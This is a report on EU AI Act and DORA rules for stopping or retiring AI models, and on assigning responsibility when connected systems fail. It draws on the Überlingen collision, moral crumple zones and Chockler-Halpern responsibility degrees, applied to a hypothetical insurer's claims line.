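*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar so that it halts "in a safe state". *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

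These articles would give the claims manager a working stop button and the authority to press it. But they concern the safe state of one system, and a state that is safe for one part can harm the rest, as happened with the Spanish power plants and Waymo's taxis. A provider could comply with Article 14 without checking how pressing the button would affect anyone else's system.

*Article 20* also requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall its high-risk system immediately if the provider has reason to think that the system breaks the Act. Under the Act, a withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it back from existing customers or disables it. The provider must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers, but the article sets no minimum notice.

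*Article 79* also lets a national authority require corrective action, including withdrawal or recall, and restrict or prohibit the system if the company does not do enough. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. For now this power is limited, because the authority has to find a breach of the Act and most of the high-risk requirements don't yet apply.

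*Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as the one behind the claims line. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Article 93 matters more to the insurer than the high-risk rules do, because such a request could stop the Reader, the Payer and the Monitor even if none of them is high-risk.

#### Duties along the value chain

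*Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Since the July amendments, a breach of this duty can lead to a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

The article does not list notice of withdrawal among the things to specify. A provider could argue that such notice counts as necessary information, but it would be wiser to write a notice period into the agreement. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises makers of general-purpose models, may publish voluntary contract terms, and a standard notice clause would fit well there.

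Article 25 also covers a company that becomes a provider by turning somebody else's system into a high-risk one. The original provider must tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes, and give it access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its standard terms may be enough to do that.

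Real supply chains fit these roles poorly. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, describes these chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the Act assumes. For example, the insurer built the Payer for its own use, so it would be both provider and deployer under the Act, while the company behind the hosted model would be the provider of that model.

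#### Monitoring interaction with other systems

The Act comes closest to treating systems as connected in *Article 72*, which requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release and, "where relevant", to analyse their interaction with other AI systems. A provider who read only the article might leave out the bank's fraud controls, because they may be ordinary software. *Recital 155*, in the Act's explanatory introduction, extends the analysis to "other devices and software", but a recital can only help courts interpret a duty, not create one.

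The July amendments did not postpone Article 72, but its monitoring can have little effect before December 2027, the earliest date on which the requirements it is meant to check apply. The Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, only three months before then. It could use them to ask providers what would happen to connected systems if theirs stopped, which the article does not require.

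#### A reason to keep old systems

The amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An owner who replaces an old system with a new design after the deadline takes on the full set of duties, which they could avoid or delay by keeping the old system. This may discourage replacements that would make people safer. The Act also leaves open whether replacing the hosted model underneath an existing system counts as a significant design change, so an owner who has to replace a model because it is being retired should get legal advice first.

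### Rules for finance

Financial firms have stricter rules about suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, most insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025, so it would probably cover the insurer even if the AI Act's high-risk rules did not. Its main provisions, as they stood when it took effect, are these:

- Article 28 requires a register of all contracts for digital services, marking those that support critical or important functions. For those functions, the firm also needs an exit strategy, with documented and tested plans for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business.
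- Article 30 requires contracts to include minimum notice periods for termination. For critical or important functions, they must also provide for a transition period during which the supplier continues the service.
- Article 31 lets the European financial supervisors designate suppliers as critical, according to how many firms rely on them, how hard they are to replace and how much damage their failure would do. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer.
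- Article 42 allows authorities, as a last resort, to make financial firms suspend their use of a critical supplier's service. The authorities must give the firms time to carry out their exit plans.

Article 30 is the closest provision here to a right to notice, but it concerns the end of a contract. A provider that retires one model and offers another could argue that the contract continues and that it owes no transition period. The insurer should therefore name the model in the contract and define its retirement there as a termination.

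Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which supplements the EU's main law on financial markets, requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at any or all trading venues. They must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The rule is unusually precise about what a stop must achieve. But a stop can't reverse completed trades, so at Knight Capital it would have limited the loss only if someone had used it within minutes.

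In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance to banks on model risk. They asked banks to consider the risk from each model and from all their models together, including interactions between models and reliance on the same data, assumptions or methods. Three systems that call one hosted model are a clear case of aggregate risk. Regulators can replace guidance without new legislation, so a firm should check which version applies before relying on it. It should also check for later amendments to DORA and the trading rules.

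### Who has no right to notice

Apart from the guidance on aggregate risk and parts of DORA, these rules mostly attach duties to one system, or to one company and its direct supplier. The people they protect with information are therefore close to the system that stops:

| Who orders the stop | Rule | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| A deployer that sees a risk | AI Act, Article 26 | The provider or distributor, and the authorities |
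| A provider whose system breaks the Act | AI Act, Article 20 | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers |
| The AI Office | AI Act, Articles 75 and 75c | The national authority before the decision, and the company under investigation |
| A financial authority | DORA, Article 42 | Financial firms, with time to leave |

This table includes neither the insurer's customers nor a company that copies the Reader's output. The July amendments require the AI Office to notify the national authority before it decides to withdraw a system, and to send its preliminary findings to the company concerned, but they don't require a comparable warning for that company's customers.

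A company that builds a system on a general-purpose model would probably have no grounds for a complaint to the European Commission if the provider retired the model without warning. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints that a model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. Those articles require providers to document a model's abilities and limits, and to take safety measures for the most powerful models, but they set no notice period for retiring a model.

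Customers are in the weakest position when a government orders the stop. According to Greenberg Traurig, the June 2026 order was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. A European insurer using the model could not have relied on its contract, because the order overrode it, and EU law would not have restored its access. It would have needed a fallback that did not depend on an American provider.

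### Registers, minimum notice and dangerous systems

The registers that financial firms keep for regulators under DORA could help with such stops. Each register lists the suppliers a firm relies on. An authority that combines the registers can see every firm that relies on a given supplier, which no single firm can do. The authority could then warn those firms, or tell whoever is considering a stop how much damage the stop would do.

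The register should name the model behind each critical function, because many companies buy hosted models through a cloud company. An entry that named only the cloud company would not show which firms would stop if one model disappeared. Adding the model would take little extra work, but firms would need to update the entry whenever the model changed. This proposal is much more modest than a public register of algorithms, and it would give attackers less information.

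A minimum notice period is harder to justify in every case, because a model may be dangerous. Let *h* be the expected harm from leaving it on for one more day, and *s* the loss its dependents avoid by having that day to prepare. Another day's notice is worth giving only while *s* is greater than *h*. When a provider retires a model to save money, *h* is little more than the cost of running it, so several months may be reasonable. If criminals are using a model to hack hospitals, *h* may exceed *s* from the first hour. For the insurer, *s* is large until its 63-day move is complete and then falls almost to zero, so notice much beyond 90 days would help it little.

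The person who decides whether to switch off a model rarely knows both how dangerous it is and how much would be lost without it. A provider or an official may understand the danger without knowing who depends on the model, while customers know their own losses but can't judge evidence that the government keeps secret. In June, even Anthropic disputed that the danger justified the order.

The law could reasonably require a minimum notice period when a provider chooses to retire a system, with an exception for danger. Anyone using the exception should have to tell a regulator why within days and set a date for reviewing the shutdown. Otherwise, a provider could describe a cost cut as a safety measure. Where the danger comes from a few abilities or a few users, the provider should first consider blocking only those. That is not always possible at short notice, as Anthropic found when it could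 not check its users' nationality.

Providers can fairly object to long notice because an old model takes up computing capacity that newer ones could use, and customers would eventually pay for it. The rule could exempt previews and apply only to models sold for general use. Notice alone would not solve the problem, since most of the developers in Kim's study still moved late when they had about six months. A customer with a critical function should therefore owe something in return for the notice, such as a tested exit plan of the kind DORA already requires.

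## Establish what happened and who answers for it

Agreeing on duties in advance settles who should act when a system stops. After a failure, somebody still has to find out who acted, what they knew, and who should answer for the harm. This is harder with connected systems, because several organisations hold the evidence and each may have contributed to the failure.

### The problem of many hands

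The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Blaming the person at the top for everything may punish someone who knew nothing about what happened, and blaming the whole organisation lets every member escape responsibility. Thompson argued for judging each person separately, by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they had a choice.

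Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of faulty software. She described three further obstacles to accountability: programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies insist on owning their software while refusing liability for it.

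Thompson's officials at least worked for one government, whose records an inquiry could demand. A wrong payment on the claims line may involve the insurer, the provider of the hosted model, a cloud company and the bank, each with its own records and lawyers. Each may be able to show that its part met its specification. There may also be no single culprit. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach, and ENTSO-E's panel concluded that no single factor would have caused the Iberian blackout on its own.

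### When the nearest operator takes the blame

When it is hard to tell who is responsible, people tend to blame whoever was at the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the pumps supplying more, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe. Yet less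 than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

The idea is a reason to ask what the operators could see and what they could have done about it. It does not excuse everyone at the controls, because Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse.

On the claims line, the clerk who approves payments is the most likely crumple zone. Suppose she has 400 payments to approve in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds each, and her screen shows the Reader's summary but not the original claim. If a payment turns out to be wrong, the insurer's records may contain little more than her name next to the word "approved".

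### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was controlling both aircraft from its Zurich centre, which was undergoing planned maintenance. This account follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. Times are in UTC.

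#### What the maintenance had switched off

To change how the centre divided its airspace, technicians put the radar into fallback mode and switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres. BFU concluded that the fallback radar was good enough for safe operation. But in that mode the controller lost a visual alert that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not know that the alert was off, and nothing on his screen indicated it.

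The controller had at first refused to give up the telephone lines because he needed them. A few minutes later the departing system manager asked again, promising that the lines would be back in about 15 minutes and saying that a backup was available. The estimate was right, but the backup developed a fault. The controller tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen airport about a delayed Airbus, which took his attention away from the other two aircraft.

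He was also alone, because his colleague had gone to rest at about 21:15, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The controller was therefore working at two screens with different scales and talking on two radio frequencies. Management had assigned a technical expert to coordinate the work and help him, but nobody had explained this to him, and he took the expert for another technician.

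Nobody had assessed the risks of doing this work at night with so few staff. The written instructions did not explain how the maintenance would affect the controllers' equipment, and neither controller had read them. The centre's manual required a warning to neighbouring centres that the main lines were off, but it did not assign this task to anyone, and nobody did it.

#### The last two minutes

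| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | An alert warned controllers in Karlsruhe, a neighbouring centre, who then tried eleven times to telephone Zurich |
| 21:34:37 | Zurich's main telephone lines were working again, but nobody told the controller |
| 21:34:49 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | Automatic systems on board told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
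| 21:35:00 | An audible alert sounded in Zurich, and nobody noticed it |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reported their descent, but the controller did not hear them because another aircraft was calling |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collided |

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without air traffic control. The two units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The Boeing's crew followed its TCAS instruction and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's, so both aircraft descended.

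According to the BFU, the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS, and the controller's late instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The combination was dangerous because the controller had no automatic way to see what TCAS had advised, and the international rules on which instruction to obey were incomplete and partly contradictory.

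Restarting the telephones also went wrong. Four calls reached the controller's desk in the last 48 seconds, three of them from Karlsruhe. BFU thinks he very probably ignored the ringing because nobody had told him that the lines were back in service. An owner who warns people before switching a system off should also tell them when it is back on.

#### Who answered for it

BFU's legal task was to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. It named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the TCAS instruction. It also named systemic causes, namely the unclear rules on TCAS and the night staffing that Skyguide's management had allowed. Courts then had to decide who was responsible in law:

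| Court | Who it held responsible |
|---|---|
| Constance, 2006 | The German state, because it had never effectively transferred the task of securing this airspace to Switzerland |
| Bülach, near Zurich, 2007 | Three Skyguide managers and the project leader for the maintenance, for negligent homicide |
| Constance, 2008 | Not the Russian airline, because any error by its pilot was insignificant |
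| Barcelona, on appeal, 2012 | Two makers of TCAS, exclusively and fully |

This account of the two Constance rulings relies on DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) and Expatica (2008). An appeal against the ruling on Germany had not yet been heard in 2008.

The Swiss trial tested the moral crumple zone most directly. The controller, Peter Nielsen, could not defend himself because a man whose wife and two children died in the crash had stabbed him to death in 2004. The managers denied guilt and blamed the controllers' conduct, according to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*. The judge rejected that defence, holding that none of the accused could excuse himself by saying somebody else might have prevented the disaster.

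The court gave three managers 12-month suspended sentences, fined the project leader and acquitted four other employees (Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty*). News reports differ on the fine. Swissinfo gives 13,500 Swiss francs and The Irish Times 150 francs, while DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) adds 90 days in jail. Swiss courts often set a fine as a number of daily amounts, and 90 days at 150 francs makes 13,500, so the three reports probably describe the same penalty.

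The Barcelona case concerned a different question, whether TCAS was a defective product. The first Barcelona court found fault only with the pilot's guide, because it did not make clear that TCAS instructions took priority over a controller's. The appeal court also found a defect in the way TCAS could reverse its instructions. *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012) compares the Swiss and Spanish judgments and finds them similar in that both blamed people or companies that had known of a weakness and failed to act. Even so, a ruling that the makers were exclusively liable is hard to reconcile with the conviction of four people at Skyguide. Ten years after the collision, courts were still reaching different conclusions from much the same evidence.

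### Keep records that can settle the question

BFU could reconstruct the last minutes to the second because it had flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings from several organisations. An owner of connected software has to arrange for such records before anything goes wrong. Suppose a customer claims €7,400 for a damaged car and the insurer pays €1,400. To find out why, an investigator would need the following:

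| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The original claim | Whether the customer wrote a 7 or a 1 |
| The Reader's output, with the version of the hosted model and the instructions given to it | Whether the Reader misread the figure, and whether an update had changed its behaviour |
| The facts and fraud rating that the Payer used, with the version of its rules | Whether the Payer relied on the Reader's figure or took the amount from somewhere else |
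| The documents that the Monitor compared | Whether the Monitor checked the original claim or only the Reader's summary |
| What the clerk's screen showed, and for how long | Whether she had a real chance to notice |
| Which alarms and checks were on | Whether a safeguard failed or somebody had switched it off |

Owners often forget to record what operators could see and hear. Zurich's radar system did not record when anyone switched the audible alert on or off, or what the fallback system displayed. The control room had no microphone, so investigators had to rely on people's memories of what they had heard. BFU recommended recording both the displays and the background sound.

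The clocks also have to agree. If two clocks can each be wrong by up to *e* seconds, and they record two events less than 2*e* seconds apart, the times alone don't show which event came first. At Überlingen, the controller's instruction came seven seconds before the TCAS instruction. If each clock could have been wrong by four seconds, investigators could not have told from the times whether the crew was already descending when TCAS told it to climb. Giving every claim a reference number and including it in each message reduces this problem, because a program can't act on a message before another program sends it.

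#### Decision provenance

Logs from separate systems show what each one did, but often not which data led to which decision. In *Decision Provenance* (2019), Jatinder Singh, Jennifer Cobbe and Chris Norval proposed recording the inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision, and its downstream effects. They focused on systems of systems, where people lose track of data as it moves between organisations.

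An investigator can follow such a chain back from the €1,400 payment to the Reader's output and the model version that produced it, then forward from that version to every other claim it read and any company that received the figures. In the earlier example of 1,200 bad payments among 100,000 claims, the insurer could therefore begin with the claims that the faulty version had read.

Provenance records can show that the Payer received a wrong figure, but not why the model misread a 7. They also cost money to store and contain personal details and trade secrets, which other companies may refuse to share. In a modest version, each company would keep its own records under a common reference number and release them only after an incident. The insurer should keep its records for longer than the 30 days that Skyguide's rules required for paper flight strips, because a customer may take much longer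 than that to notice a wrong payment.

### Accountability along the supply chain

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argue that "many hands" no longer describes only the people inside one company. A system may now depend on a chain of companies linked by flows of data, and its results come from all of them working together.

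Each company can see only part of that chain. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". The insurer knows who provides its hosted model, but probably not who labelled the data that trained it. The provider knows that the insurer calls the model, but not that both the Reader and the Monitor depend on it. So each could honestly say that it did not foresee the harm.

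A provider controls the model it hosts, but its standard terms may leave the customer responsible for the results. When the companies involved are in different countries, a victim may have to deal with several legal systems, and the companies may choose whichever legal system suits them best.

In Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues' *Accountable Software Systems*, the report of a 2023 research seminar, Jake Goldenfein points out that many organisations, with different purposes, produce and refine a training dataset before anyone uses it. An investigation may therefore need to look beyond a model's provider to the organisations that produced and refined its training data.

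Cobbe and colleagues are more convincing on the problem than on the solution, since mapping the chain does not settle who should pay. But the map shows whom to ask for records, and a contract can let a customer see one step further along the chain if it requires a supplier to name its own suppliers and preserve their logs after an incident.

### Measuring degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to put a number on each party's part in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). Their degree of responsibility is

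1/(1 + *k*),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before this party's act becomes decisive. An act is decisive if changing it alone would change the result. A party that did not contribute at all has a degree of 0.

They illustrate this with a vote between two candidates. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result alone. For each of them *k* is 0, and the degree of responsibility is 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five voters would have to switch, making the vote 6 to 5, before any one of the remaining supporters could change the result alone. So *k* is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

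On the claims line, suppose the Reader misreads a claim, the Monitor misses the error, and the insurer makes a bad payment. If either system had been right, the insurer would not have paid, so the Reader and the Monitor each have a degree of 1. If a mistake in the hosted model caused both errors, the model also has a degree of 1. These degrees add up to 3, so they can't serve as shares of a bill.

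Now suppose the Payer sends a claim to staff whenever the accident date is missing or the fraud rating is high. The Reader leaves out the date, the Fraud Scorer separately gives a high rating by mistake, and an honest customer has to wait. Correcting either error would have prevented the wait only if the other had been corrected too. That is one other change, so *k* is 1 and each system has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

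If the insurer replaced the Monitor with three checkers that decide by majority, and all three passed a bad payment, each would again have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If there were eleven checkers and all of them passed it, each would have a degree of 1/6. Each checker would be less responsible, even though the payment would be just as wrong. This is a numerical example of the problem of many hands, and it should make an owner suspicious of a procedure that collects many signatures.

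#### What the number leaves out

The formula leaves out duty, so a cleaner who could have unplugged the Payer might also get a degree of 1, depending on which acts the analyst includes. At Überlingen, an earlier instruction from the controller, a working visual alert or a second controller on duty could each have prevented the collision, so several people might get a degree of 1. That fits the judge's view that one person's failure does not excuse another's. But the court also had to ask whose job it was to act, and it acquitted half of the accused.

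The degree of responsibility also leaves out foresight, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame. This is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose an engineer lets the Reader process a claim that it will misread. If the engineer believes that the Monitor misses 5 per cent of misread claims, the degree of blame for the bad payment is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. If the engineer knows that the true figure is 60 per cent, the degree of blame is 0.60. Knowing about the linked mistakes makes the blame twelve times as great for the same act and result.

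If this measure were calculated from what people actually believed, it would reward those who avoid finding out. For example, an engineer who never tested the Monitor on real errors could go on believing the 5 per cent figure. A court would ask what the engineer should have known. Neither measure takes account of intention or the cost of preventing the harm. In the seminar report by Könighofer and colleagues, Filip Cano Córdoba describes a method for assessing evidence of intention in an automated agent. The method calculates how much the agent could influence an event and whether its decisions were close to the best ones for causing that event.

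The degree of responsibility is most useful as a check on an investigation. Investigators who use it have to list what each party could have changed, and they can't dismiss a cause simply because there were others. It should not determine a punishment or a payment.

### Can software find the agent at fault?

A team of AI agents may leave thousands of lines of logs after one failed task, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. The researchers then tested three ways of using a language model to identify that agent and step.

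The best method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5 per cent of cases but the step where the error occurred in only 14.2 per cent, and some methods did worse than random guessing. At those rates, an insurer investigating 20 failed claims would identify the right agent in about 11 and the right step in about three. Zhang and colleagues also tried OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two of the strongest reasoning models of the time, and found neither accurate enough for practical use.

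Later work has improved on this. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has the model infer the hidden cause of an error, propose a correction, and predict whether that correction would have let the task succeed. On the same collection, it found the right step in 47 per cent of failures in automatically built systems and 29 per cent in hand-built ones, compared with 17 and 12 per cent for its baseline. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, lists two benchmarks from 2026 and several newer methods, some of which turn logs into graphs of causes. Today's models are far more capable than those of early 2025, so the original figures probably understate what is now possible.

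A benchmark that attributes each failure to one agent and one step can't properly represent a bad payment for which the Reader's and the Monitor's errors were both decisive. Greater accuracy would not fix this. An insurer that dismissed a supplier because software identified it as the culprit would risk creating another moral crumple zone, in which a company rather than a person takes the blame.

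The insurer would do better to use the software to suggest where to look, and test the suggestion by replaying the claim on a copy of the line with one output corrected. If correcting the Reader's figure leads to the right payment, and correcting the Monitor's check also stops the wrong one, both contributed. The insurer should run each replay several times, which it can do only while the old versions of the systems are available.

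### Who should pay

Legal systems and industries have three main ways of responding to a failure with many causes, and they can combine them.

A no-blame investigation, such as BFU's, looks for causes and recommends changes without deciding who is liable. People can admit mistakes more freely when the investigators aren't trying to punish them. The Zurich controller spoke to investigators four times and, according to BFU, answered every question fully. The strongest objection is that such an investigation may hold nobody accountable for the harm. Skyguide's managers had tolerated single staffing for years, and a list of recommendations would have been a mild response. Prosecutors can also bring a case, but people who expect one may tell investigators less. Starrantino and Finocchiaro note that the criminal investigation of Skyguide followed the publication of BFU's report.

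Making the deployer liable gives the victim one company to claim from. The insurer's customer doesn't have to understand hosted models or prove that one misread a 7. The insurer chose the system, profits from it and can set money aside for its mistakes. But the deployer may have had little control over the failure. If the provider changed the model without notice and its contract excludes liability, the insurer pays for an error it couldn't foresee or correct, and the provider has less reason to prevent another.

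Shared liability spreads the cost among those who contributed to the harm and gives each of them a reason to be careful. Suppose a wrong decision costs a customer €10,000. A court assigns half the responsibility to the insurer, 30 per cent to the model's provider and 20 per cent to a small scanning company that has since gone bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the customer receives €8,000. Under joint and several liability, the customer can claim the full €10,000 from the insurer, which can then try to recover the others' shares from them.

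The main weakness of shared liability is that somebody has to work out each party's share. The evidence may lie beyond the accountability horizon, and Chockler and Halpern's formula can't provide the percentages. The Überlingen collision led to years of litigation in several countries. A large provider can afford such litigation much better than a customer waiting for a car repair.

For the claims line, the insurer should pay the customer in full and then agree with its suppliers how to split the cost. This keeps the customer out of the dispute. The suppliers' contracts should require them to contribute when their changes or errors caused the loss. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, takes a similar approach to defective products, including software, by letting a victim claim full compensation from any of the liable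 companies. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and lost data, so a customer whose only loss was an underpaid claim would have to rely on the insurance policy.

The insurer would still need an investigation to stop the same failure from happening again. Aviation has permanent investigators who can obtain records from several countries. The insurer has no such body, so its contracts would have to require each supplier to preserve its logs, answer questions from an independent investigator and say which version was running. In return, the insurer could promise not to use staff members' statements against them, though that promise wouldn't bind a prosecutor.
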